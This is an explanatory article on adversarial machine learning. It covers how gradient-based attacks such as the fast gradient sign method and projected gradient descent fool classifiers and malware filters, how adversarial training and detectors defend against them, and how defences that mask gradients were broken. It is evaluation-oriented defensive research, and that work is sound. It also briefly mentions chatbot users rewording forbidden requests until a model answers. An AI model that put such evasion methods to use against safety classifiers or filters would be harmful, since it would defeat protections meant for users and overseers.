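# Adversarial training and learned detectors as defences against adversarial inputs

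## Adversarial inputs and the two defences

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, without changing what the right answer is. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph and the alteration is too faint to see, but it makes the model label a dog as a cat, for example. The problem arises wherever someone gains from a model's mistake. Spammers misspell words that would identify their messages as spam, malware authors pad their files with harmless content, and chatbot users reword forbidden requests until the model answers.

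Two defences rely on learning. Adversarial training adds altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training set so that the model learns to answer them correctly. A detector is a model trained to tell altered inputs from ordinary ones, and when it flags an input, the system withholds its answer. Some writers call the detector a discriminator, but it is unrelated to the discriminator network that helps train an image generator.

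### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, n is 3,072, since each pixel has three colour values, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network computes a raw score for each label, converts the scores into probabilities, and returns the most probable label. The scores depend on the network's weights, written θ.

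Training requires a measure of error, the loss J(θ, x, y), where y is the correct label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. This loss is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Training moves the weights a little against this gradient many thousands of times.

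The same calculation also gives the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ. It has one entry per pixel value, and the entries show which values to raise and which to lower to increase the loss fastest. An attacker who has this gradient changes the pixel values without changing the weights.

### Two discoveries in 2013

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used such gradients against malware filters. The filters compute a score g(x) for each file x and flag the file as malicious when the score is positive. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and looks for the file x with the lowest score, subject to a limit on the distance between the two, d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max. The search takes small steps down the gradient and moves the file back to the limit whenever a step exceeds it. Biggio and colleagues aimed for the lowest score because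 a designer could catch a file scoring just below zero by shifting the threshold slightly.

Their main test used filters that detected malicious PDF files by counting keywords in each file's structure. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF but can hardly remove any without corrupting it, so the experiment only allowed the counts to rise. The filters were set to wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate files. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates the two classes with a flat boundary.

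In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a chosen wrong label t. Since that problem is hard to solve exactly, they instead minimised a sum, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes as c‖x − x′‖² + J(θ, x′, t). The first term keeps the altered picture x′ close to the original x, the second pushes the network's output towards label t, and the constant c sets the balance between them. The search produced altered photographs of different things that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

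Two further results from Szegedy and colleagues made this hard to dismiss as a quirk. The network correctly classified about half of the handwritten digits that random noise had made barely readable to people, but it misclassified all of the adversarial digits, which were far less distorted. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks, including ones with a different design or different training data. This property, called transfer, means that an attacker may not need access to the target model.

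### Why tiny changes add up

The most influential explanation came a year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It starts from a simple model, a linear score w·x, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the products. Adding a change η to the input adds w·η to the score. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the score rises most when every input value moves by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Reversing these moves lowers the score most. Either way, the score changes by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs.

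Suppose a classifier has 1,000 inputs with weights of size 0.1, and each input is changed by 0.03. Each change shifts the score by only 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003, but a thousand such shifts in the same direction add up to 3. If a positive score means "cat" and the original score was 2, lowering it by 3 gives −1, and the picture is no longer classified as a cat. With 10,000 inputs and weights of the same size, the shift would be 30, even though each input still changes by only 0.03.

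By the same calculation, random noise has little effect. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.03, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.003 × √1,000, or about 0.09. The attacker also changes each input by 0.03, but the effect is over thirty times larger, purely because the signs of the changes match those of the weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks inherit the weakness because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. This would also explain transfer, since models trained for the same task learn similar weights, and changing an input in a direction that fools one model tends to fool another. To test this, the researchers altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the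 time. A much less linear classifier matched the deep network's label in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong.

Some evidence contradicts the literal version of this account. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each. If the explanation held strictly, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region or nearly so. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the line between the two and found that it crossed many regions, and that adversarial directions tended to cross more regions than random ones did. The paper concludes that the central assumption is false. That may be too strong a verdict on the explanation as a whole, since a path can cross many regions and still climb steadily if neighbouring regions have similar slopes. But the sum above is exact only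 for linear models and is at best a rough guide for deep networks.

### The perturbation budget

An attacker who may change anything can replace the dog with a cat, and then the model is right to answer "cat". Experiments therefore fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance. Most work on images uses one of two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single input value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel, each by no more than ε. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker make a few large changes or many small ones.

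In the example with 1,000 inputs, the change measures 0.03 in ℓ∞ and 0.03 × √1,000 ≈ 0.95 in ℓ2. A budget of 0.03 in ℓ2 would be far tighter and would let the score shift by only about 0.09. Readers therefore need to know which distance is used to interpret a value of ε.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) uses the customary ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight steps, or about 0.031 of the full range.

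Such budgets are a convenient substitute for the real requirement, which is that the correct label stays the same. Outside images, that requirement can be quite different. A malicious PDF need not look like its original, but it must still open and run its exploit, so Biggio and colleagues measured distance by the number of keywords added.

### What the attacker knows

The budget is one part of a threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence itself, arguing that without one no experiment could properly contradict the defender's claim. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides attacks by goal into untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, and targeted attacks, which need a particular one. Untargeted attacks are easier to carry out.

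Knowledge matters most when comparing defences. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels for a classifier protected by a detector:

- An attacker with zero knowledge attacks the bare classifier, unaware that there is a detector.
- An attacker with limited knowledge knows which kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.
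- An attacker with perfect knowledge has the parameters of both models and can search for an input that fools them together.

An informed attacker knows of the defence and designs the attack against it, which makes the attack adaptive. An attacker with limited knowledge can still do well by training a substitute model, attacking it, and relying on the attack to transfer to the target. Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker only 100 sample files, labelled with the target filter's verdicts, and evasion succeeded only slightly less often than with full access. Researchers still compare attackers with different levels of knowledge. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) keeps the attacker's goal and permitted changes fixed and raises only the knowledge, from an attacker with a lookalike model to one who knows several of the system's components.

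It is debatable whether a fully informed attacker is a fair test. Fenaux and colleagues consider attacks that need full access to a model's parameters unrealistic against most deployed systems, because their owners guard the parameters. They regard attacks transferred from a substitute model as the more serious threat. Yet in their own experiments, with nine attacks and 181 models, attackers gained just from knowing whether the target had a defence. On CIFAR-10, attacks built on undefended substitutes lowered the accuracy of undefended targets by an average of 49.2 points more than attacks built on the best defended substitute. Against defended targets, defended substitutes lowered accuracy by at least 4.6 points more than undefended ones. Secrecy therefore gives a system some protection, but a defence that works only while it stays secret fails once the secret is out, and only tests against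 informed attackers can show whether a defence would survive that.

### Answering or refusing

Both defences can use the same altered pictures for training, but with different labels. Adversarial training labels an altered picture of a dog "dog", while a detector's training set labels it "altered". With adversarial training alone, the system still answers every input, whereas a detector lets it abstain, or withhold its prediction.

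Two figures describe a classifier that must always answer. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally the attack would be the worst one possible, and an input would count only if the classifier gave the right label for every version of it within distance ε. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, writes the corresponding error rate, the robust risk, as the average over test inputs of

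max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1[f(x̂) ≠ y],

where the bracket equals 1 if the classifier f errs on the altered input x̂ and 0 if it does not. A single harmful version is enough to lose the input.

No experiment can try every version of an input, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate unless somebody proves that no harmful version exists. In the PDF study, an early example, neural networks seemed much harder to evade than support vector machines, but only because their score was almost flat in many places, which left the attack without a slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term to the attack that drew the file towards known legitimate files, the search could progress again and evaded the same networks much more often.

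Tramèr makes two changes to the rule for a system that may abstain. An altered input counts as an error only if the system gives it a wrong label, so refusing it is a success. The system must also classify the unaltered original correctly, and refusing the original is an error.

| Input | Response | System that must answer | System that may abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Correct label | Success | Success |
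| Unaltered | Wrong label | Error | Error |
| Unaltered | Refusal | Not possible | Error |
| Altered | Correct label | Success | Success |
| Altered | Wrong label | Error | Error |
| Altered | Refusal | Not possible | Success |

If refusing clean inputs were not penalised, a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 clean pictures correctly, but its detector refuses 5 of those 95. Clean accuracy is then 90%. If an attacker can alter 30 of the remaining 90 pictures so that they pass the detector and get a wrong label, robust accuracy with abstention is 60%.

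A detector's false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it wrongly flags. The defender can usually choose this rate, because most detectors give each input a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms, so detection rates are comparable only at the same false positive rate. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for language models, fixes the rate at 5% and then at 1%, which is closer to what would be acceptable in a deployed system.

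Tramèr's rule treats refusing a clean input as being as bad as misclassifying it, which suits a benchmark but few real systems. *When Not to Classify* (2017) gives the example of biometric access control, where letting in a stranger is much worse than turning away an authorised person who can try again. If a refusal is a tenth as bad as an error, the best policy is to refuse whenever the chance of error exceeds one in ten. A system that must act at once, such as a car approaching a stop sign, gains much less from being able to refuse. Using such a threshold also requires a reliable estimate of the chance of error, and the classifier's own confidence is not reliable enough, because networks often misclassify adversarial inputs with high confidence.

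## Training on single-step adversarial examples

Adversarial training needs new altered inputs throughout training, because an input that fools the network may no longer fool it once its weights have changed. The search that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 was too slow for this. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with an attack that computes the gradient only once per input.

### The fast gradient sign method

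The attack changes an input x with correct label y to

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The sign function turns each positive entry of the gradient into +1 and each negative entry into −1. Every input value therefore moves by exactly ε, in the direction that increases the loss. Training then minimises a mixed objective,

α·J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·J(θ, x′, y),

where the first term is the loss on the clean input and the second is the loss on the altered one, with the same correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues used α = 0.5, their first guess, in all their experiments.

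A logistic model with two inputs shows the arithmetic. It computes a score s = w·x and predicts label +1 when s is positive. If the correct label is +1, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). In this example, the weights w are (2, −1), the input x is (1, 1), the correct label is +1 and ε = 0.5.

1. The clean score is 2 − 1 = 1, so the model is right, with a loss of 0.313.
2. Lowering the first input and raising the second increases the loss, so the signs are (−1, +1) and the altered input is (0.5, 1.5).
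3. The new score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The model is now wrong, and the loss is 0.974.
4. With α = 0.5, the mixed loss is (0.313 + 0.974)/2 = 0.644.

One gradient descent step on this mixed loss, with a learning rate of 1, changes the weights to about (2.29, −0.40). The clean score rises to 1.89, and the lowest score the attacker can now reach is 0.55, so the model classifies both the clean and adversarial inputs correctly.

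The method is exact for a logistic model, whose score is linear, but only approximate for a deep network, because the gradient at x describes the loss only very close to x.

### Early results on handwritten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They set ε to 0.25, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. People can still read digits altered this much, since nearly every MNIST pixel is either black or white. An undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training.

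Adversarial training also slightly lowered the error rate on unaltered digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and in a larger network from 1.14% to an average of 0.782%. Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection, with error rates for two kinds of noise of 86.2% and 90.4% on altered digits.

The defended network misclassified 19.6% of digits altered to fool the undefended network, slightly more than the 17.9% it misclassified when attacked directly. Full access to a model should help an attacker, so the direct attack was evidently missing some harmful inputs.

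### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet network on single-step adversarial examples and found suspiciously high accuracy on attacked images, higher than on clean ones. The network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images, but between 86.2% and 88.7% of images altered by the fast gradient sign method with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255.

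Kurakin and colleagues named this effect label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and a single step produces a simple, predictable pattern. A network that sees many such patterns in training can learn to infer the label from them. They count a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies an image altered using the true label but misclassifies the same image altered without it. When they re-examined the MNIST network from 2014, they found 79 leaked labels among the 10,000 test digits, too few to have stood out beside its many errors.

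The remedy was an attack that never uses the true label and instead takes one step towards the label the network considers least likely. With this attack in both training and testing, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and between 72.0% and 73.4% on altered ones, a more believable result.

Removing the true label may not fully solve the problem. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect in networks whose training examples were built without true labels. In those networks, a small step along the gradient could lower the loss, which suggests that the gradient had become misleading.

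### Gradient masking

Stronger attacks confirmed that networks trained on single-step examples could still be fooled. In the main experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, a network trained on least-likely-label examples correctly classified 73.9% of images altered in a single step with a budget of 16/255. When the attack took many small steps towards the least likely label, accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network.

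Kurakin and colleagues still saw some indirect protection against attackers without access to the network. Between two networks of the same design, 56% of successful single-step (fast-gradient) examples transferred, compared with 13% of successful many-step examples. Such attackers would therefore have to rely on single-step examples, which the defended network seemed to resist.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that this reassurance was false. Single-step training can reduce the loss on altered inputs in two ways. Either the network becomes robust, so that no harmful input exists within the budget, or its loss surface bends near each training input, so that the gradient there points towards a harmless change. The second outcome is called gradient masking. The training loss is equally low in both cases.

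Suppose an input is a single number, 0.5, and the budget is 0.1. The loss is low everywhere to the left of 0.5. To the right, it falls slightly until 0.51, then climbs steeply to a high value at 0.6. The gradient at 0.5 points left, so the single-step attack moves to 0.4, where the loss is low. The model therefore appears robust to the attack during training, although it still misclassifies 0.6, which is also within the budget.

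Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet and found that the single-step attack reached 19% of the loss reached by an iterative attack on an ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's but pointed in directions that did little to help the attack, whereas the surface of the 2013 PDF filters had been flat.

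They then designed an attack to get around the bend. It first moves every pixel up or down at random by half the budget, then computes the gradient at the new point and uses the other half for a step along the gradient's signs. In the one-number example, a random move to 0.55 would give the attack the true slope, and its next step would reach 0.6. Against the trained ImageNet network, adding the random move raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack that took two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one based on the network's gradient.

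### Borrowing examples from other models

Gradient masking is possible because the network being trained also determines the examples it trains on. As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which generates some of the examples from other networks with fixed weights. The network being trained cannot weaken these examples by changing its own loss surface, and many of them still fool it because adversarial inputs transfer between networks.

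The error rates below are for the Inception v3 architecture on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/256. The last column gives the error rate under the most damaging of 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

| Training | Clean images | Single-step attack on the network itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
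| With examples from two other networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| With examples from three other networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

In the second row, an attacker with no access to the network did more damage than one who used its gradient directly, so the network's results against direct attacks were falsely reassuring. Training on borrowed examples reduced the damage from transferred attacks by about seven points and slightly lowered clean accuracy. Adding a third source of borrowed examples barely helped against transferred attacks and weakened the network against direct ones.

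Ensemble training did not protect against an attacker with full access to the model. The random-step and iterative attacks succeeded about as often as they had against models trained with the ordinary single-step method. Ensemble training is therefore useful only when the attacker cannot access the model's parameters.

### The revival with random starting points

A random first step can also be part of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on examples from their randomised attack. The network reached over 90% accuracy against that attack but only 18.0% against projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps within the budget. Three years later, in *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) made this kind of training work with a different random start. They drew a separate random value between −ε and ε for each pixel, took one gradient-sign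 step from there, and clipped the total change to the budget.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, this small change made a large difference:

| Start of the attack used in training | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| A random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| A random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| A random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

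Wong and colleagues also showed robustness without relying on any attack. On MNIST, they used an exact verification method to prove that a small network trained this way classified 96.8% of digits correctly under every change of up to 0.1. Training the same network with PGD gave 96.7%.

"Fast is better than free" describes single-step training as being as effective as PGD training, but its CIFAR-10 results only partly support this. A network trained on seven-step PGD examples, with similar techniques to speed up training, reached 50.69% accuracy against PGD attacks, over four points more than the best single-step result.

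Wong and colleagues trained a network to 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes using single-step adversarial examples, while the original PGD recipe took 4,966 minutes on their hardware. Most of the reduction came from a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which cut PGD training to about 17 minutes. Replacing PGD with a single step then made training a little under three times faster.

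### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are examples of what Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against PGD rises at first, then collapses, often to zero, within a few epochs (passes through the training data). Meanwhile, as *SORA* (2026) notes, accuracy against the single-step attack rises rapidly, so a defender who tests only with that attack sees an improvement. Stopping before the collapse preserves some of the robustness. In the run without a random start, it left 38.86% accuracy against PGD.

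A random start makes the collapse less likely but does not rule it out. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that on CIFAR-10 it only delayed the collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. There are at least two explanations for why it helps at all:

- *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the benefit to shorter perturbations. After a random start, many pixels end up changed by less than ε, and a gradient predicts the loss better over a shorter distance. The advantage runs out at larger budgets, where the collapse returns.
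- *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the random start helps a network recover from a collapse that has begun. In its experiments, training without a random start stayed robust if a few batches of PGD examples followed each collapse. (A batch is the small group of images used for one update of the weights.)

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found some warning of the collapse in a few "abnormal" examples that appear beforehand, for which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it.

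Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches to observe the collapse in finer detail. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Before the collapse, the single-step attack and PGD perturbed images in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 means the same direction), but afterwards the similarity was zero. The training attack had become harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean images.

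Pan then asked why training does not correct this. He moved the weights in a straight line from a running average of their recent values, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along the line, but robust accuracy fell by 69–77%. Because training follows only the slope of its own loss, which is nearly flat here, it does almost nothing to move the weights back.

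### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Recent remedies mostly discourage the network from changing its scores much when an input is altered. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, keep the single-step attack but replace the loss on the altered input with an upper bound on it. If f is the list of scores for a clean input and Δ is the change in those scores under attack, the bound is

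J(f) + Δ·∇J(f) + ¼‖Δ‖².

The last term penalises any large change in the scores, even one that barely changes the loss. In the logistic example, with the score split between the two labels as s/2 and −s/2, the bound is 0.998 and the true altered loss is 0.974. You and Lee report that the substitution makes existing fast methods more robust, and they attribute the gain to a smoother loss surface.

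Pan's method also penalises differences between the model's scores for clean and altered images. As a safeguard, it measures accuracy against PGD on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch, and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has fallen more than eight points below its best value. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it.

The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small images, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. Each figure comes from the best network saved during training, so if a run collapsed late, its figure shows the robustness it had before the collapse.

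| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, no random start | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| Single-step, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| LIET, a single-step method from 2025 | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| Multi-step | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| Multi-step with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

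On these figures, single-step training has caught up with multi-step training of the same network. Pan's method took 1.05 hours per run, against about 2 hours for multi-step training. Its lead over LIET, which Pan also co-developed, is only about half a point. The comparison figures come from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), another work Pan co-wrote, so an independent replication would be valuable.

The reset explains less of the result than the paper's title might suggest. It never triggered on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, and it triggered in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs. Its timing was critical in that run, which finished at 50.61% with the eight-point threshold and at 7.94% with a ten-point one. The reset also failed with plain single-step training, the method in which Pan had measured the drift, because the running average eventually drifted too.

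Four runs without a collapse are also weak evidence that the problem has gone, since Pan calculates that they are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Relying on one dataset is risky too. An earlier remedy, which penalises abnormal examples, reached 47.38% on CIFAR-10 in the same benchmark but averaged 8.74% on Tiny-ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points between runs. One of Pan's runs without the reset lost its robustness on test images while its accuracy against PGD on the held-out images stayed high, so his safeguard would not have detected the failure.

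## Training on multi-step adversarial examples

Single-step training fails when its one step misses harmful inputs nearby, so the natural remedy is to search more thoroughly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks with such a search and defined exactly what the search should find. Their method became the standard form of adversarial training.

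### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each input with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here δ is the change to the input and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximisation to find the worst change for fixed weights, and the defender solves the outer minimisation to find weights that reduce the damage from the worst change. The objective needs no separate term for clean inputs because the maximisation already includes δ = 0.

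If the worst-case loss on an input is below 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), the network gives the correct label a probability above one half under every attack within the budget, so none of them can succeed on that input. This guarantee holds only for the true maximum loss, which nobody can compute for a large network. The fast gradient sign method approximates it in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) gives a better approximation.

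### Projected gradient descent

PGD takes an image x with correct label y, a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps.

1. Draw a random value between −ε and ε for each pixel value and add it to x. This gives the starting point x⁰.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point xᵗ.
3. Move every pixel value by α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
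4. Project the result back into the budget. Any value that is now more than ε from its original returns to the nearest permitted value, and any value outside the range of valid colours returns to the edge of that range.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 for the chosen number of steps and return the last point.

Lines 2 to 4 amount to the formula

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where Π is the projection. Suppose a colour value is originally 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the random start is 105 and the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 107, then to 109, which the projection lowers to 108. It remains there unless the gradient changes sign.

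The random start helps when the loss surface is bent. In the earlier one-number example, where a single step from 0.5 went the wrong way, PGD reaches the harmful input at 0.6 from any start between 0.51 and 0.6, which is 45% of the permitted range. An attacker can run PGD again from other starts and keep the best result. In training, one start per image is enough, because each image gets a new start in every epoch.

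For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3.

Each attack step requires its own forward and backward pass through the network, so by a simple count, ten steps plus the weight update take eleven times as much compute as ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the figure at nine times. A likely reason for the difference is that an attack step needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights.

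### Why the search must be good

After PGD alters a batch of images, training treats them as fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights. It isn't obvious that this lowers the worst-case loss, since the worst alteration may change when the weights do.

Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which the step is correct. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss an attacker can cause on one input. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights varies continuously, and a single alteration δ* reaches the maximum, then

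∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ J(θ, x + δ*, y).

The defender can find the worst alteration, hold it fixed and differentiate as usual. A very small change in the weights may shift the worst alteration slightly, but the attacker gains almost nothing from that shift.

Neural networks do not quite meet these conditions, because their common building blocks switch abruptly between two linear pieces, which creates kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink.

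When several alterations tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient at one of them does not always lower the worst-case loss, although Mądry and colleagues claim that it does. Suppose the network has one weight, θ = 0, and the loss is 1 + θ under one alteration and 1 − θ under another. A step against the gradient of the first loss makes θ negative, which lowers the first loss but raises the second by the same amount, so the worst-case loss rises.

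The most serious gap is that PGD finds only local maxima. The theorem then applies only to the region in which the alteration found is the worst. If the search misses a more harmful alteration elsewhere, the update may not make the network more robust to it.

Mądry and colleagues examined this gap experimentally by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They acknowledged that even many random starts could miss isolated points with much higher loss.

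### Results and the role of capacity

The table gives the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255. The wide network has layers ten times as wide as the narrow one.

| Network | Training examples | Clean images | Single-step attack | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Clean | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | Single-step | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | Seven-step PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
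| Wide | Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | Single-step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The wide network trained on PGD examples had 50.0% accuracy against the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% against an attack with almost three times as many steps. Its accuracy was 64.2% against examples made on an independently trained copy of the network. The network was still far from secure, and adversarial training also lowered its accuracy on clean inputs by about eight percentage points.

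The results on MNIST were much better. With a budget of 0.3, the network correctly classified 98.8% of clean digits and 93.2% of digits altered by one 40-step run of PGD. Accuracy was still 89.3% against 100-step PGD with 20 random restarts, where a digit counts as misclassified if any run succeeds.

Part of the reason may be that MNIST allows a simple defence. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of the trained network used only three of its 32 filters, each of which passed on a pixel's brightness only above some threshold. Small changes to dark pixels therefore had no effect on the rest of the network. This suits digits that are almost entirely black and white, but photographs have many intermediate shades. But when the researchers built such features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD still fooled them on every test image.

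Robust classification also requires a larger network. A robust classifier has to separate boxes, each containing every permitted version of an input, rather than single points. A straight line that separates the points may cut through several boxes, so the boundary has to be more complicated. The smallest MNIST networks in the study could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained on PGD examples they gave the same answer for every input.

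The benefit of capacity was less even on CIFAR-10. When both were trained on PGD examples, the wide network was 7.9 percentage points more accurate than the narrow one on clean images but only 2.1 points more accurate against 20-step PGD.

### The retest of 2018

At first, PGD training was one of many defences with impressive results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers reported robustness to attackers with full access to the model but did not prove it. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking built into their design, which deprived attacks of useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets the original papers had set.

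They found three ways in which the designs spoiled the gradient, and they had an answer to each.

- **Steps that cannot be differentiated.** Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoded value changes only in jumps, which leaves no slope to follow. The attackers ran the real network forwards but substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
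- **Randomness.** One defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. The attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. Accuracy fell from 32.8% under the strongest attack in the original paper to zero.
- **Long internal loops.** PixelDefend repeatedly adjusts an image to make it look more like the training data before classifying it. Differentiating through all the adjustments gives useless gradients, so the attackers treated the whole procedure as if it returned its input unchanged. Accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

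PGD training held up against the attacks, keeping 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with the original result. The only other defence that held up, a variant that trains on adversarial examples from a previously trained network, had been reported as much less robust. It kept about 15% accuracy at roughly half the perturbation budget, where PGD training keeps over 70%.

One reason for the difference is that PGD training adds nothing to the network that could block a gradient. The attacks worked as intended but found no harmful alteration for about half of the images. Another reason is that the training attack was strong. A network can learn gradients that misdirect a single step from a known point, but misdirecting many steps from a random start is much harder.

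Adversarial training can fail if the attack used in training is too weak, because the network learns to resist the wrong examples. This happened with thermometer encoding, which was combined with adversarial training using a multi-step attack adapted to the encoding. The reported accuracy was 80%, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%, which is worse than PGD training achieves without the encoding.

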